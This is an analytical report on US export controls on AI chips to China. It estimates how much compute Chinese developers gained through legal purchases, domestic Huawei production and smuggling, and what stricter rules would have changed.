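# Chip export controls and Chinese AI developers: what stricter rules would have changed, and how to estimate it

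## The export rules, the routes to compute, and the question asked

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to sell the fastest artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), officials have denied those licenses by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and has revised them repeatedly, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Chinese developers still obtained a great deal of computing power, much of it legally, and trained capable models with it. Whether stricter rules would have slowed them depends on how much computing power those rules would have removed and how many months of progress that computing power was worth.

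### What the chips do

Compute is the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Most of it goes into multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of these calculations in parallel, which is why GPUs displaced ordinary processors for AI work (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added circuits that do only matrix arithmetic. Few firms make competitive AI chips. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia, Google and Amazon together accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. This concentration gives the US government something to control.

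Developers use the chips in three ways. Training is the long run, on thousands of linked chips, that produces a model. Experiments are the many smaller runs that help researchers decide what to put into the next training run. Serving, or inference, is running the finished model for its users. Training needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Serving depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory, because the chip must reread the model for each fragment of text it generates.

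These uses now overlap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigned for tighter controls, pointed out in April 2025 that developers now run models in bulk to generate training data and to train by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A chip that is good only for serving models therefore also helps to build the next one.

### The rules and the chips they caught

BIS measures a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP):

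TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000.

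Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The rule covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia avoided the requirement by cutting the links to 400 GB/s while keeping processing speed nearly the same, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The table shows what followed. Its entries up to 2025 are based mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

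| Date | What BIS did | What the rule caught | What stayed open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Required licenses for chips with both high TPP and fast links | A100, H100 | A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to comply |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link test; added a test of TPP per unit of chip area | A800, H800 | H20, which Nvidia designed to comply |
| December 2024 | Required licenses for high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Parts and machines that Chinese chipmakers need | H20, with its memory already mounted |
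| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | H20, for about three months | H20 again, once BIS agreed to license it that summer |
| January 2026 | Replaced default denial with case-by-case review for a middle tier of chips | Faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, stay under default denial | H200 and AMD's MI325X, on conditions |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for chips in data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Large-scale remote access | Remote access below a size limit |

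The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the agency issued the second rule because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI. From November 17, 2023, a chip required a license if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92 per square millimeter. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a more modest density. The H20's TPP, calculated from published chip counts, is about 2,400, which is where the lower tier begins, and Nvidia evidently designed the chip with the rule in mind.

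The December 2024 rule targeted Chinese chip production. BIS began requiring a license for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, as a separate part, but not for HBM already attached to a processor. The H20 came with HBM attached, so Chinese buyers could still import the memory on that chip, while Chinese chipmakers could no longer import it separately without a license.

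The US restricted exports of the H20 to China in April 2025. BIS approved sales again in August, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, but by then Chinese regulators had begun to raise security concerns about the chip.

### The January 2026 licensing rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to China in return for a payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule that took effect on January 15. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s that were already on sale in the United States. This last condition excludes new chips designed to fit the limits, an approach Nvidia had used twice before.

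Applicants must certify that the sale meets several conditions. It must not make American customers wait longer for their chips, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the maker's shipments of that chip to American customers. Companies may measure this limit in units or in total performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit for the H200 therefore rises only as long as American customers keep buying it.

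The opening also applied only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that reach China through a third country and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

The amount permitted was also a poor guide to the amount delivered. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee on February 24, 2026, that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. The January rule had therefore added nothing to Chinese compute by that date, regardless of how many chips it permitted.

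### Four routes

Chinese developers get compute in four ways: buying foreign chips legally, buying chips from Chinese designers (above all Huawei's Ascend line), buying chips smuggled into China in breach of US rules, and using remote access, which means renting or running chips in data centers outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip on every route, treats legal purchases of foreign chips as the firmest figure because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. It calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties."

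The routes overlap. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million chip dies (the bare processors, before packaging) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. This breached US rules, but the Ascend chips that Huawei built with the dies normally appear in the statistics as domestic production. Closing one route also enlarges another, because, as ChinaTalk argues, the H20 restriction of 2025 gave Chinese firms more reason to buy smuggled chips. Every estimate of a stricter rule's effect therefore needs a substitution rate, which is the share of the denied compute that buyers replace through other routes.

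### One unit for different chips

Analysts add up different chips, such as the Ascend and the H20, by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk, which follows the method of the research group Epoch AI, converts 197,789 A100s into 62,363 H100e, or about 0.32 each. An H800 counts as 1 because its 8-bit speed matches the H100's. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to other chips and its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing, but H100e doesn't reflect either change.

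For most of the chips discussed here, H100e is TPP on a different scale. Multiplying a chip's H100e by 16,000 gives its approximate TPP, which for the A100 is about 5,000, just above the 2022 threshold of 4,800. Both measures count only arithmetic performance.

Converting chips to H100e by arithmetic speed understates how useful the H20 is for serving models. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, and the H200 and H100 are equal in arithmetic, so it counts as 0.15 H100e. But it has very fast memory, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it outperforms the H100 by 20 percent at serving models. A thousand H20s therefore appear in the tables as 150 H100e but would do the serving work of about 1,200 H100s, an eightfold difference. The right conversion depends on what the buyer wanted the chips for. This is by far the largest problem with the unit, and it affects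 the chip at the center of the policy argument in 2024 and 2025.

For Chinese chips, the error is in the opposite direction. ChinaTalk's totals imply 0.77 H100e for Huawei's Ascend 910C, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that the chip performs 60 percent as well as an H100.

Adding up H100e also assumes that many slow chips can replace a few fast ones. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang argued in a podcast interview, discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, that if AI is a parallel problem, China can use four or ten times as many chips. This argument has some merit for serving, where separate chips can answer separate users. But in training, the chips must constantly exchange results, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains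 that they sit idle when the links between them are slow. Nvidia's links run more than ten times faster than the standard connection on the Ascend 910C, though Huawei has since built a faster network of its own.

H100e remains the common unit because its inputs are public and nobody has agreed on a better one. It is a fair measure of training capacity for Nvidia's full-strength chips, but H20 figures always need checking.

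### What "stricter" has to mean

A counterfactual is what would have happened under a different, stated rule, with everything the rule does not affect unchanged. The effect of "stricter export controls" is too vague to estimate without specifying the rule, the date it takes effect, how well officials enforce it, and whose compute is in question.

The effect of a stricter rule can differ greatly between China as a whole and a single company. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek relied on a few thousand H800s. Banning the H800 from the start would have removed a modest part of the compute China later had, but it would have deprived DeepSeek of the chips on which it trained its best-known model, unless the company had outbid another buyer for replacements.

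Rules can be stricter in their text, in their timing or in their enforcement, and these make three different counterfactuals.

Stricter rule text changes which chips need a license. If BIS had left the link test out of the 2022 rule, Nvidia could not have sold the A800 or the H800 in China. Those legal sales came to about 155,000 H100e on ChinaTalk's figures. The loss would have been smaller than that, because Nvidia would presumably have designed something like the H20 a year earlier. An estimate therefore cannot treat Nvidia's chip designs as unaffected by the rule.

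Under earlier timing, the rules stay the same but take effect sooner. By the Institute for Progress's count, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it, and DeepSeek bought H800s during that time. Advance notice matters as much as the date. Word of the December 2024 memory controls leaked almost six months ahead, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. When companies asked for longer transition periods, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

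Better enforcement reduces the number of breaches without changing the rules' text or dates. It could have stopped chip smuggling and Huawei's use of shell companies to obtain dies, but not sales of the H800, which were legal.

Some of the largest quantities do not fall clearly under either the text of the rules or their enforcement. A separate rule already barred the use of H20s in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. The Institute for Progress calculated that the buyers of 1.3 million H20s would have needed around 500 separate data centers to comply, and concluded that the orders were probably illegal under existing rules. If so, blocking the H20 earlier would have required enforcing that rule, though the more common reading is that it required a new one.

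Remote access raises the same difficulty. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 it took the position that its 2023 rule had prohibited such services to Chinese companies all along, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. An estimate of what "better enforcement" would have achieved can roughly double depending on whether it includes rented chips, so whoever makes the estimate has to state which legal reading they use.

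Estimates also differ in whether they count the chips a country has at a given date or the chips it adds in a given year. Export rules limit additions but don't remove chips already installed, so even a severe rule changes the total slowly. ChinaTalk counts about 116,000 H800s, all sold between the rules of October 2022 and October 2023. These chips made up more than half of all the compute China had bought legally from abroad by the end of that period, but they make up 4 percent of ChinaTalk's later total for all four routes, which is 2.8 million H100e with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Estimating what DeepSeek could have trained in 2024 requires a figure close to the first share, while the second is relevant to Chinese compute two years later.

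## Sales and production records: chips bought legally and chips made in China

Legal purchases are the best documented of the four routes because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. But the companies rarely say how many chips they sold, so analysts have to estimate the number from revenue. Chinese production is harder to count. Huawei, the largest maker, has no public shareholders to report to, and outside analysts disagree about its output.

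### From revenue to chip counts

ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases uses data from Epoch AI. Three Epoch researchers, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain the method. For each Nvidia chip and each quarter, they calculate:

Chips sold = revenue from AI computing products × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports the revenue figure almost directly. Its accounts separate computing products from networking equipment, and Epoch treats 95 to 99 percent of the computing revenue as hardware. Epoch estimates each chip's share of that revenue mostly from what executives tell investors on earnings calls. Prices are the least reliable input, because large buyers negotiate privately and Epoch has to rely on press reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch accounts for these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation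 many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from stated ranges, and reports the spread of the results.

Anyone can redo the estimate of H20 sales by dividing revenue by price. In Nvidia's fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, the H20 brought in about 13 percent of the company's $102.3 billion in computing revenue, or $13.3 billion. At Epoch's central price of $12,200 per chip, that is 1.09 million chips. In spring 2025 Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s at about $11,400 each, or roughly 400,000 chips. The total is 1.49 million, practically the same as ChinaTalk's figure. The estimate depends heavily on the price, however. Reported prices for 2024 ran from $10,000 to $15,000, and across that range the first year's sales could be between 0.89 and 1.33 million chips.

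Epoch's model can be tested against sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025, which make a good check of the general method. He said the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and three million newer Blackwell chips. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 7 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell. Huang's figures left out China, so they don't test the model's estimates for China.

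Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so analysts can assign practically all sales of these chips to Chinese customers. The exceptions look small. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that in the fiscal quarter after the April 2025 license requirement, Nvidia sold no H20s in China and about $650 million worth elsewhere. China's share of A100 sales is harder to estimate because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so Epoch AI has to infer it from Nvidia's disclosures about its Chinese revenue.

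### What Chinese companies bought legally

The table gives ChinaTalk's count as of April 2026, rounded to the nearest hundred H100e.

| Chip | Maker | Period of legal sale to China | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,400 |
| MI250X | AMD | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,200 |
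| H800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,400 |
| H20 | Nvidia | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 |
| MI308X | AMD | Until April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | | about 1,970,000 | about 463,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents for the total, and most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. More than four-fifths of the compute in the table reached China after the first controls took effect, in chips that Nvidia and AMD had adapted to comply with the rules.

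H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but slightly less than half of the total in H100 equivalents. The Institute for Progress rates an H20 above an H100 for serving models, so the H20s would match about 1.8 million H100s at that task.

ChinaTalk's estimate for the MI308X is probably too high. Its figures imply 0.66 H100e per chip, or a TPP of more than 10,000. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have needed a license since November 2023, and AMD designed the MI308X to avoid that requirement, so each chip can be worth at most 0.3 H100e. This would cut the MI308X estimate to less than 10,000 H100e. The correction is well within ChinaTalk's range and hardly changes the total.

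A count by the market research firm IDC is harder to reconcile with ChinaTalk's. IDC put Nvidia's shipments in China at about 2.2 million cards and AMD's at 160,000, according to a Reuters report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Both figures exceed ChinaTalk's totals for all years combined. IDC may be counting weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out, which would make the gap smaller in H100e than in units, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it is.

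### The H200 in 2026

ChinaTalk's count leaves out the H200 because the orders were still unconfirmed in April 2026. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. When President Trump announced the policy in December 2025, Chinese regulators asked the large technology companies how many H200s they needed. They also considered allowing imports only to companies that bought Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing ultimately withheld approval for large imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters.

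An H200 counts as one H100e, so the chips in Hong Kong amounted to more compute than everything in the table above. Tens of thousands of chips are known to have reached Chinese companies.

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure isn't limited to the H200. If all the sales had been H200s, at the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch assumes for Hopper chips in 2025, they would have amounted to 80,000 to 109,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost $13 billion to $18 billion at the same prices, so most of them can't have been part of that quarter's sales unless the Reuters figure is much too high. A recorded sale also doesn't show that a chip entered the mainland.

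On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before, and Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had left Nvidia the previous week. But Chinese buyers may have been unable to get the licensed chips even before the halt. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. The halt was still in place in the days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen on November 19.

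The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Its estimate of the chips' computing power was fair, but it assumed that Beijing would let them in. For most of 2026, Chinese import policy limited how many H200s China received. If the United States had kept its ban on the H200, China would have lost only the chips that got through, a small fraction of what the US rule allowed.

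### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates Chinese production at about 904,000 H100e (90 percent range 560,000 to 1.1 million), roughly twice the legal imports.

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
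| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

The figures for several of the small makers stop around mid-2025, earlier than the rest, so their part of the total is slightly out of date. This hardly affects the total, since Huawei accounts for 78 percent of the compute.

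ChinaTalk considers these figures more reliable than those for smuggled or rented chips because they come from company reports. That is true of makers that are listed or preparing to list, but Epoch's numbers for Huawei combine estimates by outside analysts, which differ widely. For 2024, most sources put output of the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000. For 2025, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000 Ascend chips.

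Epoch settled on about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for 2025, mainly because SemiAnalysis published far more detail than the other sources. The mix matters as much as the total, because a 910C counts as more than twice as many H100 equivalents (H100e) as a 910B. Epoch's figures convert to about 530,000 H100e for the year, and Bernstein's convert to about 390,000 at the same rates.

IDC's figure for Huawei, about 812,000 chips, is very close to Epoch's total for 2025, but Huawei's revenue is harder to reconcile with that total. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the company's AI chip revenue for 2025 at $7.5 billion. For 800,000 chips, that is about $9,400 each, less than Chinese buyers paid for an H20. Either Huawei sells its chips very cheaply, or it sold fewer than 800,000 and kept the rest for its own data centers,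 or the count is too high. Huawei does run Ascends in its own data centers, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the low revenue per chip.

### Why paper specifications overstate usable compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power in the year before April 2026, measured by the chips' rated speed. It adds that rated speed may not reflect real performance. There are several reasons to expect real performance to be lower.

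Some of the ratings are guesses. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is double the 16-bit speed. For the 910B, published 16-bit speeds range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. Chips that have been tested performed below their ratings. If the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, 650,000 of them equal 390,000 H100e rather than 499,000.

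Software makes a large difference too. The most demanding AI developers have spent years correcting CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Epoch AI describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its output from Western hardware.

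Specifications for whole systems also need careful reading. Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them together, and its next system will connect up to 8,192. Each chip can send one terabyte per second into the shared network, but Epoch AI explains that this speed isn't guaranteed between two distant chips, because the data has to pass through several shared links that may be congested. In Nvidia's racks of 72 chips, every chip can reach every other at full speed.

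The shortfall may shrink, because Chinese developers need more compute and have good reason to help Huawei fix its software. Nobody has published measurements across enough chips and tasks to show how large the shortfall is today, so the 904,000 H100e is best treated as an upper estimate of useful training capacity. Whether it is also an upper estimate for serving models is less clear, because H100e does not account for memory bandwidth.

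### The dies from TSMC

Much of the production counted as domestic used dies that Huawei's shell companies ordered from TSMC in Taiwan. The Institute for Progress counted more than two million of these dies, and higher estimates are close to three million. Epoch AI cites a teardown in which engineers found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's 910C.

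The share of Huawei's output that used these TSMC dies is uncertain. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so the chips in ChinaTalk's table needed about 1.9 million working dies. The TSMC supply could in principle have covered all of them, but it covered fewer because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, also made Ascend dies, and some of the TSMC dies will have been lost in packaging or kept in stock.

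You et al. suggest that the Commerce Department's low figure for 2025, 200,000 Ascends, may include only chips made entirely within China. If so, about 600,000 of the 800,000 chips Huawei produced that year relied on foreign dies, foreign memory or both. The 910C, in which engineers found the TSMC dies, accounts for 55 percent of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's table. Better enforcement against the companies that placed the orders could therefore have removed a large part of the production counted as domestic, though SMIC would have replaced some of it.

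### Memory, tools and yield

Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2026 depends mostly on how much memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million of them this year, which agrees with a figure in the Wall Street Journal, and breaks down the total by the source of the chips' memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
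| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

So about a third of the chips use foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of it before the December 2024 rule took effect, enough for one to two million Ascends, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Half of this year's chips are 950PRs, which use no HBM and therefore read their memory at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei intends them for processing the user's input, which needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than producing the answer.

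Controls on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Without them, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips, and Epoch expects the gap to stay about twofold through 2030.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one:

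Share of working dies ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then 26 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies, the size used in the 910C, would work, compared with 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies. Huawei moved from the larger size to the smaller one for the Ascend 950, and Epoch thinks it did so because SMIC now has to make the dies that TSMC made before. The smaller dies lower the chip's rated performance. The 950 is rated at about half an H100 at 8-bit precision, compared with 0.77 of an H100 for the older 910C, although the two ratings use different 8-bit number formats.

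The 1.5 million Ascends are equivalent to 880,000 H100e. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips totaling 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent within Epoch's range of estimates. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The reason for the gap changes over that period. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 200 to 1. By 2028 growth in Chinese memory production should cut the first ratio to 11. But Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's, raising the second ratio to 9 and leaving a gap of about 100 to 1. These forecasts depend heavily on how quickly CXMT expands, but Huawei would come close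 to Nvidia only if they were wrong by a very large factor.

### Horinger: counting chips from above

These counts all cover chips made or sold, but satellite images can show whether the chips are switched on. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a data center Huawei owns in Inner Mongolia, building by building. The researchers treat a building as operational when it is structurally complete and its cooling fans are turning, which shows up as colored streaks in the images. They estimate power from the cooling equipment, then estimate computing capacity from the power, company statements and the chips available at the time.

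By this method the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, using 910B and 910C chips and 170 megawatts of power. That is about 12 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for all the Ascends Huawei has made and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on its assumption about how full the buildings are. For a building due to open in early 2028, Epoch AI multiplies a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger district. At about half an H100e per chip, this adds about 37,000 H100e and brings the projected total to 141,000. The true figure is higher if Huawei fills its own buildings faster than its neighbors fill theirs, and satellite images cannot show how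 full the buildings are.

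## Court cases, market reports and customs data: chips smuggled into China

Researchers use indictments, journalists' interviews with sellers, and trade statistics to estimate how many chips entered China in breach of US rules. The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports and Chinese production are right, smuggled chips account for about a third of the compute inside China at the central estimate, and 18 to 54 percent across the range.

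Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China and averaged them. The diversion estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate starts with China's gray market, where selling smuggled chips is not itself illegal. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two methods should give similar totals.

### The recorded cases

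The diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The table groups the smaller entries. Epoch AI rounds its figures, so they do not add up exactly to its totals.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment, unproven |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports; Singapore is investigating |
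| Two sets of server sales in Singapore | 15,600 | 15,600 | Fraud charges, unproven |
| Three large deals described by journalists | 9,200 | 9,200 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Four small cases | 2,100 | 1,700 | Indictments and press reports |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of the compute. US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The prosecutors give a definite figure for only part of this, saying that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. With the same mix of chips, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the amount listed for Supermicro. But they also allege that the company receiving the servers could not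 have stored or used so many, and that most of them went to China.

Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI says that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the 50,000-GPU difference as possibly smuggled. The gap is weak evidence that the GPUs were shipped to China, since they could also be in storage or have gone to a buyer elsewhere.

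In a newer and much larger allegation, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, so they would come to at most 240,000 H100e. Reuters could not verify the claim. The number is far above Megaspeed's known imports, so other companies in the network would have had to supply many of the chips. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that Nvidia has told The Information it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched."

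The two Singapore entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, add up to the $390 million of transactions in a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud, as Fortune (2025) reported. Police have now charged four people and four companies in such cases. The charges concern false statements to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore does not enforce US export rules, so even convictions would not prove that the chips reached China. The chip counts are estimates, equal to the dollar value divided by $25,000.

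The best-established case is small. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 because the plea agreement indicates that this many reached China. An estimate based on a case's headline value can therefore be several times the number of chips delivered.

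Prosecutors have brought further cases since Epoch AI published its list. In October 2026 they charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a US supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. These charges are unproven too. One shipment of 27 servers was worth about $7.6 million, Outlook India reports. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server holds the usual eight.

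Malaysia introduced its own controls on US-made AI chips in 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers worth $12.9 million in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*, and another 30 worth about $12 million in October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials link the same network to at least five cases, with seizures totaling over $25 million. The June and October seizures account for nearly all of that value. Officials have not disclosed the chip models or the final destination. Whatever the destination, seized chips should not be counted among those China received.

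### From recorded cases to a total

Epoch AI first discounts the list for doubtful allegations. It assumes that reports of this kind are about 80 percent accurate, with a 90 percent range of 61 to 94 percent. For the two large cases, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. Setting both cases to the middle of their ranges reduces the total from 282,000 H100e to about 191,000, and applying the 80 percent factor reduces it to 153,000.

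The next step scales this up for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

Total smuggled = discounted recorded cases ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled compute that has come to light. The table applies different rates to the same recorded cases.

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after discounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
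| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion side gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The discounted totals at detection rates of 10 and 80 percent span nearly the same range, so the detection rate accounts for most of the spread.

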